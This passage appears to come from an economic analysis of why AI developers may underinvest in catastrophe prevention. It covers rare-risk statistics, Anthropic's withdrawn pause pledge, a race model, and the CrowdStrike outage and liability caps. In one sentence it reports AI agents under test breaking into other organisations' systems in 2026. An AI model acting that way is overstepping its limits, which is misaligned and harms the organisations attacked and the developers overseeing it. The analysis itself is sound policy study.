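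An absence of accidents is weak evidence that a rare accident is impossible. Suppose that each of n independent trials has the same chance p of an accident. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For ten years without a catastrophe, the formula gives an upper bound of 30% a year, but the approximation is rough for so few trials, and the exact figure is 26%. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a risk hundreds of times larger than the 0.10% in the base example. Lowering the upper bound to 0.10% would take about 3,000 such years.

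Ten years without a disaster would also provide almost no evidence about whether a precaution had worked. The chance of such a decade is 99.0% if the yearly risk is 0.10%, and 99.5% if the precaution has halved that risk. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the precaution had halved the risk would raise that estimate only to 50.1%. A decade without a disaster justifies worrying slightly less, but it does not justify treating the risk as zero.

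Counting conversations instead of years gives the same upper bound on the yearly rate. If people have a billion conversations with AI models over ten years and none causes a catastrophe, the upper bound is 3 in a billion per conversation. At 100 million conversations a year, that is 0.3 catastrophes a year.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are alike. Guttentag and Herring give the example of a plain that floods once every 25 years on average. If its landscape and climate stay the same, several centuries of records give a good estimate of the risk. Economies change so much between crises that old records are far less useful.

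AI models change within months, and a new one may have abilities or access to other computers that its predecessors lacked. Ten safe years with chatbots that only wrote text would be poor evidence about the safety of AI agents. If only the latest year is comparable, n is 1, and a clean record rules out only risks above 95%. Newer models might also be safer, but the old record is not evidence of that either.

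The trials are also not independent. Developers reuse data and methods from one model to the next, so several models may have the same flaw. Millions of copies of one model would all share its flaws, and a situation that triggers a flaw in one copy could trigger it in many. A company that counted each copy's safe operation as separate evidence would be too confident in the model's safety.

A good understanding of how something works can make up for a short track record. People know the odds of a fair coin without tossing it, but nobody understands frontier models nearly that well. Near misses also help people estimate risk, and counting only catastrophes would leave out warnings such as the intrusions of 2026.

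### Why full liability may not be enough

Suppose that the developer in the base example can pay for the whole harm and is certain to have to, but its owners perceive only a tenth of the reduction in risk that the $200 million precaution would bring. They expect to gain

0.00005 × $2 trillion = $100 million

so they skip the precaution. They would have to perceive at least a fifth of the true reduction before buying it. Perceiving a tenth has the same effect on this decision as being able to lose only a tenth of the harm, $200 billion.

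The result is just as bad if owners can choose how much to spend, with each $200 million of care halving the risk as before. Owners who put the initial risk at 0.01% instead of 0.10% expect to pay $200 million a year in damages if they take no care. This is below the $289 million at which care starts to seem worthwhile, so they spend nothing. They would still spend nothing under a negligence rule, because meeting the standard would cost $559 million, more than the damages they expect to pay. Making owners richer or lawsuits more certain would not correct their estimate of the risk.

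### Do warnings lead to precautions?

The leaders of AI developers warn of catastrophe in public, and Anthropic included such warnings in its share prospectus. Anyone making the market failure argument therefore has to explain why people who know about a risk might still spend too little on preventing it.

Pandemic insurance shows that public warnings can have little effect on what companies buy. Doyle, who ran the insurance broker Marsh, notes that a World Economic Forum report sponsored by Marsh's parent company had warned of a global pandemic for many years. In May 2018 Marsh launched a policy to cover business lost in a pandemic. Insurance Journal's *This Insurance Would Have Helped in Coronavirus Crisis But Nobody Bought It* (2020) reports that no company had bought it when COVID-19 arrived, and that demand then soared.

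Doyle blames both the cost of pandemic cover and customers' reluctance to insure against something that had not happened for decades. Marsh sells such policies, so it has an interest in portraying customers who declined them as shortsighted. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because the companies that declined to buy were mostly not the ones giving the warnings, whereas AI executives both warn of the danger and decide how much to spend on preventing it.

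### Bond prices and transformative AI

Long-term interest rates offer a way to check whether investors take extreme outcomes from AI seriously. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so either expectation should raise rates, as Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) explains. Greater uncertainty about the future could lower rates, because people save more as a precaution.

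*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines the yields on US government bonds around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Long-term yields fell, and at some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points and lasted about six weeks.

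Bond yields move for many other reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the results with those for randomly chosen dates in the same calendar years. At many maturities, the falls were larger than chance would readily explain. They then used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, to sort the releases. Yields fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner. The pattern did not depend on any one, two or three releases.

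It is much harder to tell what investors believed. In a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi show that the average release could have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or it could have lowered the expected yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. The second explanation would mean that faster AI progress made investors think extreme outcomes less likely. An extreme outcome is either a disaster like human extinction or abundance so great that an extra dollar has no value, and yields alone cannot separate the two.

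Yields may also fall even if investors neither expect lower growth nor fear disaster less. AI profits may go to wealthy households that save much of their income and buy bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post about research with Howard Kung and James Paron, also disputes that falling yields must mean lower growth expectations. As Andrews and Farboodi describe that research, good news about AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer.

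The study is evidence that investors as a group do not ignore AI's wider effects, but it does not show that they give catastrophe the right weight, or even any weight. Government bond traders also don't decide how much an AI developer spends on precautions.

### Optimistic founders and vivid disasters

Trout distinguishes myopia from optimism. Myopic people underestimate how common a disaster is in general, while optimistic people may know the average risk but think their own is lower. An AI executive can therefore sincerely warn that the industry might cause a catastrophe and still expect a rival to cause it. If the executive puts the yearly risk at 0.10% for a typical developer and 0.01% for their own company, the company will behave like the mistaken owners in the example.

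Trout cites research that founders of technology start-ups tend to be unusually optimistic, overconfident and willing to take risks. Venture capital investors encourage this because they expect most start-ups to fail and want the few successes to grow very fast. He adds that frontier AI is a young industry that has not had a major accident, and that older firms in industries that have had catastrophes tend to manage such risks better. This evidence makes underinvestment plausible, but it is indirect, because the research is about founders in general and nobody has shown that the people running frontier developers underestimate catastrophic risk.

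Short tenures could lead managers to neglect rare disasters even if nobody underestimates the risk. Trout quotes John Downer, a scholar of catastrophic technologies, who argues that managers hold their posts too briefly for companies to make them accountable for preventing very rare accidents. At a yearly risk of 0.10%, a manager who stays five years has a 99.5% chance of leaving before an accident happens. This argument applies better to someone running a single project than to founders who keep large stakes for many years.

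The same psychology can also make people worry too much. Trout notes that people tend to overestimate the chance of vivid events, and that they either round very small chances down to zero or give them far too much weight. An AI takeover is easy to picture even though it has never happened, because novels, films and researchers' scenarios describe it in detail. Executives who spend years discussing such scenarios might overestimate the danger and take more care as a result.

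Overestimating the risk could even offset limited liability. If the owners with only $130 billion to lose thought the precaution reduced the risk ten times as much as it does, they would value it at $650 million and buy it. But fear of a disaster does not always make precautions more attractive. Someone who thinks that catastrophe is nearly certain whatever the company does will see little benefit in another safety test. A fearful company may also spend its money on preventing the most dramatic scenario rather than a duller failure that is more likely.

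Nobody knows the true risk, so nobody can tell whether AI developers overestimate or underestimate it on average. Even if they were right on average, the developer that most underestimates the risk might act first. Suppose five developers are considering the same dangerous release, which has a 0.10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and they estimate that chance at 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.10%, 0.15% and 0.18%. The average is right, but the developer with the lowest estimate has the least reason to wait. Trout calls this a version of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction is often the one who has most overestimated what the prize is worth. Frequent bidders can learn from their losses, but a developer may never get the chance to learn from a catastrophe.

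## Competition: Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

A developer that judges a risk correctly, and could pay for the harm, may still skip a precaution because its rivals won't wait. The profit it would lose to rivals through delay is d in the comparison between society's gain and the owners' gain. Outsiders can rarely observe competition having this effect, because companies don't announce which precautions they left out. Anthropic is an unusual case. In 2023 it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, giving competition as the main reason.

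### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes, which it defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the safety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, belonged at level 3. Anthropic would have to secure such a model against theft before training it and against misuse before releasing it.

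Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and whenever the effective computing power used to train it quadrupled. It designed the tests to give a warning while the model was still somewhat below the dangerous level. If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In effect, it agreed to pay c + d, however large d turned out to be.

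In a footnote, Anthropic said that, to avoid a "race to the bottom", it would not treat its own models as acceptable just because other companies' models were equally dangerous. Rivals' actions could justify an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

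Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version of the policy, in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still required the company to pause training a new model if it was as capable as one that Anthropic could not yet secure properly. But a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

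This reasoning works better for misuse than for accidents. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, Anthropic's safeguards prevent very little. But each developer's models add their own risk of an accident. Suppose five developers each have a 0.10% yearly chance of an accident, independently of one another. The chance of at least one accident is 0.499%. If one developer halves its own risk, the total falls to 0.449%. That is almost exactly the reduction it would achieve if it were the only developer.

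### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its level 3 protections whatever happens. Security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model is now mostly a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had.

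The company now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safety measure that a rival has introduced at a similar cost, but it doesn't commit to delaying for this.

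d is likely to be small in both situations where Anthropic would delay. A company with a long lead has few customers to lose by waiting, and a company whose rivals have all taken a precaution only matches them by taking it too. The promise does not cover the case where the market failure argument predicts too little care, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless.

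Anthropic has since softened the change. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) explains that an April revision clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the commitments do not cover. But a freedom to pause is less useful to others than a promise, because a rival deciding whether to wait cannot count on it.

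### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic describes its main reason for withdrawing the pledge as a "collective action problem", in which each party does what is best for itself or its cause and everyone ends up worse off. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. Semafor cites an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

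Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons in its announcement of the new policy. Its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some safeguards for later levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research institute, had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

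The episode is weaker evidence of underinvestment than it may seem, because nobody observed Anthropic skipping a precaution. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it had put the level 3 safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost. It withdrew the pledge before keeping it became expensive. Competition is also a more flattering explanation for the withdrawal than profit. Still, Anthropic markets itself on safety, so it had reason to keep its best-known safety promise, and it concluded that it couldn't do so alone.

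The same history offers some support for Amodei's "race to the top". Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed it. But those rivals copied the policy when following it still required fairly small sacrifices, which does not show whether they would copy a long and costly pause.

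### How critics read the change

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in the newsletter thezvi, says Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. It is debatable whether this broke a promise, since the policy had contained the escape clause since 2024. Williams and Freund accept that the promise was always conditional, but say Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and did not correct people who thought so.

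They also think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. The promise therefore raised R, the business the company would lose even if it never paid damages. A pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, because pausing is expensive. People are unlikely to be as alarmed if Anthropic instead publishes a report that the risk is too high and releases the model anyway.

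Even so, Williams and Freund came to view the rewrite more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also think the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because the admission would have triggered expensive safeguards or a halt. This problem resembles disaster myopia, except that the company would profit from its misjudgement. The new policy instead requires regular reports on overall risk, which Anthropic can publish without having to stop anything, though the company still largely assesses its own risks.

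Their sharpest criticism is that if, as Anthropic says, the problem is one of collective action and regulation is the way to solve it, the company should push harder for regulation than it has. They also suggest promises Anthropic could keep whatever its rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

### Two developers and one precaution

The base example can show how d produces this problem. Two developers each have owners who can lose $1 trillion, so the $200 million precaution is worth $500 million a year to each developer's owners. If both developers take it, neither gains an advantage over the other, and each is $300 million better off.

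A developer that takes the precaution alone releases its models later and loses $400 million in profit as customers move to its rival, which leaves it $100 million worse off overall. In this example, the rival gains only $250 million, because it has to rent extra computers at short notice to serve the new customers. The table shows each developer's yearly gain or loss compared with the case where both skip the precaution.

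| | B takes the precaution | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the precaution** | A +$300 million, B +$300 million | A −$100 million, B +$250 million |
| **A skips it** | A +$250 million, B −$100 million | No change for either |

A does best by taking the precaution if B takes it and skipping it if B skips it. Both developers may therefore skip the precaution, even though each would prefer that both take it. Society then loses $1.6 billion a year, because each developer's precaution is worth $800 million a year more to society than it costs.

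A's best choice depends on the probability r that it assigns to B taking the precaution. A expects to gain $(400r − 100) million by taking the precaution and $250r million by skipping it, so taking it is better only if r is above two-thirds. An outside inspector who could tell each developer what the other was doing might be enough to solve the problem, without fines or laws.

A small change in the numbers makes the problem much harder. If the rival kept the whole $400 million, A would be $100 million better off skipping the precaution whatever B did, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Trust would not solve this, because a developer certain that its rival would take the precaution would still gain by skipping it, so someone would have to punish developers that did. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors suits the first version of the example, but in the second a purely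 profit-seeking company would not want to keep it.

Coordination would not help if the owners could lose only $130 billion, because they would skip the precaution even without rivals.

### A model of the race

Developers may also fear losing more than a year's customers. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Each of n teams has a skill level c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's s. The losers' precautions make no difference because they never build the AI.

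A team receives 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and that all choose the same s. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × s × e/μ. But 1/n of the time it would have won anyway, and it has now made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

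s = μ/(n × e)

If this is greater than 1, every team chooses perfect safety. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity grows. Safety rises with μ, because when skill varies a lot, reducing safety is less likely to change who wins.

If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e), so less skilled teams take more risks to keep up. If every team's skill is public, only the two best teams matter. The leader can set s as high as Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If s were any higher, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake. The next table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and s is capped at 1.

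| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any skill level | Each team knows its own | All skill levels are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* calls the effect of information surprising. A team that does not know where it stands has less reason to gamble than one that knows it is slightly behind and can see what a gamble might win. But public information is not always the most dangerous. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if all skill levels are public, 78% if each team knows only its own, and 50% if no team knows any of them.

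More information helped in the two-developer example because each developer needed to know whether its rival was being careful. In the race, the teams instead learn how skilled their rivals are. An inspector might therefore reduce the danger by confirming that a company followed its safety rules, but increase it by revealing how close the company was to a breakthrough.

The percentages follow from assumptions that Armstrong and colleagues chose for simplicity, so they are not forecasts. The model leaves out customers, courts, insurers and regulators, and it treats competition as a single race that ends when one developer wins. In 2026 several developers release new AI systems every few months, and a company that falls behind can catch up, so falling behind may do much less harm to a company than it does in the model. The model describes a company's incentives better the closer the company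 thinks it is to a decisive and permanent lead.

### Why competition does not ruin safety everywhere

Car makers, airlines and drug companies also compete, and most of their products are reasonably safe. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield ask what might make AI different. As in Askell's talk, the answer depends on whether pressure from customers, liability law and regulation is strong enough to keep AI products safe.

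An airline that skimped on maintenance would save money for a while, but after a crash it would lose passengers and owe compensation to the victims' families. The regulator might also ground its planes before any crash. Because its rivals have to meet the same maintenance rules, a careful airline loses little business by following them, so regulation brings d close to zero, whatever it does to the other terms.

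Each of these protections may be weaker for tail failures in AI. Buyers can judge whether a model writes good code, but not whether its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is 0.05% or 0.10%, and most of the harm would fall on other people anyway. Limited liability weakens the threat of lawsuits if the harm is large enough. Regulation is the least settled of the three. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. These rules reduce d only if they also stop a careless company from publishing a weak plan and moving ahead of the others.

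Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five conditions that make cooperation easier, and each corresponds to a number in the two-developer example. "High trust" means a high r. "Shared upside" is the $300 million that each developer gains if both take the precaution, and "shared downside" is what each loses if neither does. "Low exposure" means a small loss from being the only careful developer, and in the example this loss is $100 million. "Low advantage" means a small gain from being the only careless one. Reducing the loss from being the only careful developer to $25 million would lower the trust needed from two-thirds to one-third.

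They also suggest correcting mistaken beliefs, such as overestimates of how much developers' interests conflict. In the race model, if two hostile teams are persuaded that a rival's safe success would be half as good as their own, e falls from 1 to 0.5. When skill levels are public and μ is 2, this cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%.

### Developers would die in an extinction too

A strong objection to these arguments is that AI executives could not escape human extinction the way a factory owner can move upstream of the pollution. Developers should therefore take great care to avoid causing it, whatever their shareholders want.

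The objection has some force, particularly when founders control the company. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of it, or roughly 1.4% each, so a precaution that costs the company $200 million a year costs each of them about $2.9 million. Suppose it lowers the yearly chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. A founder with a stake worth about $20 billion might gladly pay $5 million a year for that reduction. Such a founder would support the precaution as long as it cost the company less than $350 million a year.

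But other people would benefit too. If 8 billion people were each willing to pay $10 a year for the same reduction in risk, the precaution would be worth $80 billion a year, more than 200 times what the founder would have the company spend. That figure leaves out future generations, who would lose the most. Fear of death gives developers a reason to take some care, but it reflects only their own share of the loss. It gives them much less reason to prevent smaller catastrophes, because an accident that did $2 trillion of damage would probably leave the people who ran the company alive.

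Executives may also have a personal reason to hurry. A 60-year-old American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in the next year. Someone that age who expects powerful AI to cure most diseases soon after it arrives might accept nearly a percentage point of extra extinction risk to get it a year sooner. That trade would be worse for younger people and for those who care about their grandchildren.

The race model already assumes that a disaster harms developers along with everyone else, since every team then receives nothing. Teams still cut safety because each one accepts a slightly higher chance of disaster in exchange for a better chance of winning.

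Developers can also race for unselfish reasons. Suppose two developers each believe that their own AI would have a 5% chance of causing extinction, or 8% if they rushed, and that their rival's would have a 10% chance. Each concludes that the world is safer if it rushes and wins, so both rush. If they are in fact equally careful, the world now faces an 8% risk instead of 5%, and both may still believe they did the right thing. Anthropic uses the same reasoning when it argues that careless developers would set the pace if it paused. The argument may well be correct for Anthropic, but every other developer can make it too, and Trout's evidence on founders' optimism suggests that too many of them would believe it.

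### Calls to slow down in 2026

Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter that year, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of frontier AI if necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

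This is what one would expect from people who want to be more careful but fear doing so alone. A company that believed safety always paid for itself would not need a mechanism to slow its rivals. The letter is still weak evidence about how much profit anyone would give up, because signing it required very little sacrifice and the signatories asked for a way to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown. Established companies may also benefit from rules that newcomers find harder to meet.

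Amodei went further in September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

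OpenAI's pledge is a small example of one developer's promise making another's easier. Evaluators inside a company could also raise r, because they could see whether the company was really taking the precautions it claimed. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. The two companies are also only part of the industry, and Anthropic's policy requires it to wait for careful competitors only if all competitors with highly capable models have contained the risk.

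Both companies did pause some training in 2026, after AI agents under test broke into other organisations' systems. Fortune reports that some people in the industry credited the letter, although one well-known commentator added that the companies should pause "proactively" next time. The pauses are evidence that competition does not make stopping impossible. But they came after public incidents, when each company had reason to expect the other to stop as well. A developer considering a precaution against a disaster that has never happened lacks that reason to expect its rivals to do the same.

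## Contracts: the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The optimists' argument is strongest for harm to business customers, because it requires only that customers act in their own interest. A developer whose model keeps failing has to lower its prices or lose renewals, so it pays for the harm even if no customer sues.

### How customers pay for care

Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives a small example of efficient care. An accident would cause a loss of 100, which can be read as dollars, and has a 15% chance of happening if the injurer takes no care. Moderate care costs $3 and lowers the chance to 10%, while high care costs $6 and lowers it to 8%. Moderate care is efficient because the cost of care plus the expected loss is lowest, at $13. Without liability, the injurer in the example takes no care.

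The outcome changes if the victim is a customer who knows the odds. Suppose the product costs $50 to make, competition keeps its price equal to its cost, and the customer bears any loss.

| Care | Price | Expected loss | Price plus expected loss | The same total if the customer perceives a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $15 | $65 | $51.50 |
| Moderate | $53 | $10 | $63 | $54.00 |
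| High | $56 | $8 | $64 | $56.80 |

Informed customers buy the product made with moderate care because it costs them least overall, so the market reaches the efficient level of care without court intervention. Customers who perceive only a tenth of the risk buy the product made with little care, and sellers who take more care lose these customers. In this example, customers must perceive at least 60% of the true risk to pay for moderate care. If they overestimate the risk by more than half, they pay for too much care.

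Customers may also know the average risk but be unable to tell a careful seller from a careless one. A seller that spent $3 on care could not charge more for it, so no seller would spend the money. A warranty can solve this problem. A seller that promises to cover the loss expects to pay out $15 per sale if it takes no care and $10 if it takes moderate care. The careful seller can offer the product with a warranty for $63, while the careless one has to charge $65, and the customer doesn't need to know either seller's methods.

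A liability cap, a limit on damages set by contract or statute, weakens the warranty. If the contract caps the payout at $10, moderate care lowers the seller's expected payout by only 50 cents, from $1.50 to $1, so the seller won't spend $3 on it.

### One faulty update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, software that protects computers against hackers. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a defective update. AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that 8.5 million computers crashed, including those of several airlines. Most of the airlines restarted their systems within hours and returned to normal within days. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers, and estimated its costs at more than $500 million.

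The outage is a good test of the optimists' argument because the customers were mostly businesses and governments with strong reasons to choose carefully. CrowdStrike says in its annual report for the year to January 2026 that customers often take considerable time to evaluate and test Falcon before buying it. But a customer that tests software before signing a contract learns little about an update that arrives a year later. Companies that test an AI model and then receive new versions every few months have the same problem.

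Delta says a very cheap precaution would have prevented the crash. It alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on one computer, according to the judge in Delta's lawsuit, whom Stempel quotes in Reuters. No court has yet ruled on that allegation.

If Delta is right, limits on liability are a poor explanation for the missing test. The outage has cost CrowdStrike nearly $200 million, so a company that cared only about its own profit would have run a test that cost almost nothing. A mistake or disaster myopia explains the omission better. A liability cap matters more for expensive precautions, such as releasing each update to a few customers first and waiting to see what happens. But a slower release isn't necessarily safer, because it leaves the other customers exposed to new kinds of attack for longer.

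### Delta's claim and the liability cap

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court in October 2024, and CrowdStrike has sued Delta. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Gross negligence is carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake, and American courts often refuse to let a contract limit the damages for it.

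Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* stresses the claims Delta lost in the same ruling, including intentional misrepresentation and fraud by omission. It quotes CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, as confident that the contract would cap any remaining claims "in the single-digit-millions of dollars". Even $10 million would be 2% of what Delta says it lost. CrowdStrike could easily pay $500 million, so if Carlinsky is right, Delta will bear most of its loss because of the contract, not because of any risk of bankruptcy.

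CrowdStrike (2026) told investors in its report for the quarter to April that it and Delta were still gathering evidence. A jury might still award Delta far more than the cap, which would make CrowdStrike's final bill much larger.

Delta could not easily have avoided a cap on damages by choosing another supplier. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer and chief executive, told the magazine Security Management that most cybersecurity vendors' contracts exclude or limit such damages. Competition had apparently not led vendors to offer full compensation.

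There is a reasonable case for some limit on the vendor's liability. United Airlines cancelled about 1,500 flights in the same outage, roughly a fifth as many as Delta. The two airlines may have relied on Falcon to different degrees, but part of the harm probably depended on how quickly each could restore its own systems. If CrowdStrike had promised to pay every customer's losses in full, customers would have had less reason to keep backups and practise using them. A cap gives customers a reason to take care too, but with a cap at 2% of the loss, the vendor bears very little of that loss.

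### What CrowdStrike paid

The next table shows CrowdStrike's expenses from the outage after deducting expected insurance payments. The first two figures come from CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, and the third from its report for the quarter to April 2026.

| Period | Expenses after insurance |
|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $60.1 million |
| Year to January 2026 | $117.7 million |
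| February to April 2026 | $18.1 million |
| Total | $195.9 million |

Delta claims that it alone lost more than two and a half times this total. The combined losses of all customers were certainly larger. An average loss of just $100 per crashed computer would add up to $850 million, over four times CrowdStrike's expenses.

The comparison still overstates how much CrowdStrike compensates victims, because its expenses include legal and other professional fees as well as any payments to victims. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as "immaterial", meaning too small to matter to investors, and says its insurance will cover all of them.

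CrowdStrike also offered what it calls customer commitment packages. Its incentives have included longer subscriptions, discounts and extra software modules, which have some value to customers but cost CrowdStrike less than cash would. Its adjusted gross margin on subscriptions is 82%, according to the German report *CrowdStrike Aktie*, so supplying a dollar's worth of subscription costs it about 18 cents on average. It gives up more than that if the customer would have bought the extra software anyway. Free modules may also make it harder for a customer to leave.

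Some customers may have recovered much more than others. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that in July 2026 a cyber insurer told a court it owed United nothing for the outage because third parties had already compensated the airline in full. The insurer had an interest in saying so, but if it is right, private arrangements worked much better for United than a lawsuit has so far worked for Delta.

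### Did customers leave?

CrowdStrike could also lose business, which is R in the comparison between society's gain and the owners' gain. In its annual report, the company said that some customers postponed purchases or ended or did not renew their contracts, and that competitors approached its customers aggressively. This is the market discipline that optimists describe. CrowdStrike responded by investing in testing, software resilience and tools that give customers more control.

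Most customers could not leave immediately, because CrowdStrike's subscriptions typically last one to three years and most do not allow early cancellation unless the company fails to perform. By late 2026, every one-year and two-year contract signed before the outage would have come up for renewal, but CrowdStrike's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, was still growing. It reached $6.26 billion at the end of October 2026, up 27% in a year. In June, CrowdStrike (2026) cited "continued strong retention" as one reason for its confidence.

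Investors also seem to have forgiven CrowdStrike. In November 2026, 24/7 Wall St. put the company's market value at about $235 billion and took its chief executive's claim of a record quarter as the clearest sign that it had recovered from the outage. The $195.9 million in expenses is less than 0.1% of that value.

CrowdStrike may still have lost considerable business because of the outage. Demand for protection against AI-enabled attacks and for securing AI agents has grown since 2024, and the company might have grown faster without the outage. Customers may also have had good reasons to stay. Switching security software is expensive and carries its own risks, and a vendor that has just had a disaster may be more careful than one that hasn't. Customers can sensibly forgive a past failure because they are choosing a supplier for the future. But if a vendor expects most customers to forgive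 a rare failure, it has less incentive to prevent one.

### The passengers

Delta's passengers had contracts with the airline, so they weren't strictly third parties, but they had no contract with CrowdStrike. Some sued CrowdStrike for the cost of new flights, hotels and medication and for missed work, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025). A federal court dismissed the case in June 2025. As CrowdStrike explained when it announced the ruling, a federal airline deregulation law overrides state-law claims related to airline services, even when passengers sue a supplier instead of the airline.

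The federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in May without giving reasons (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The passengers then asked all of the court's judges to rehear the case (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). The ruling has little bearing on AI in general because it rests on a law specific to aviation.

Passengers got some compensation through their contracts with Delta, which says it provided millions of dollars' worth of refunds, hotel rooms, food and help with baggage. Delta can try to recover such costs from CrowdStrike, so contracts can in principle pass a passenger's loss back to the company that caused it. But a liability cap in the contract between the airline and its supplier leaves the airline to bear any loss above the cap.

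### What AI contracts promise

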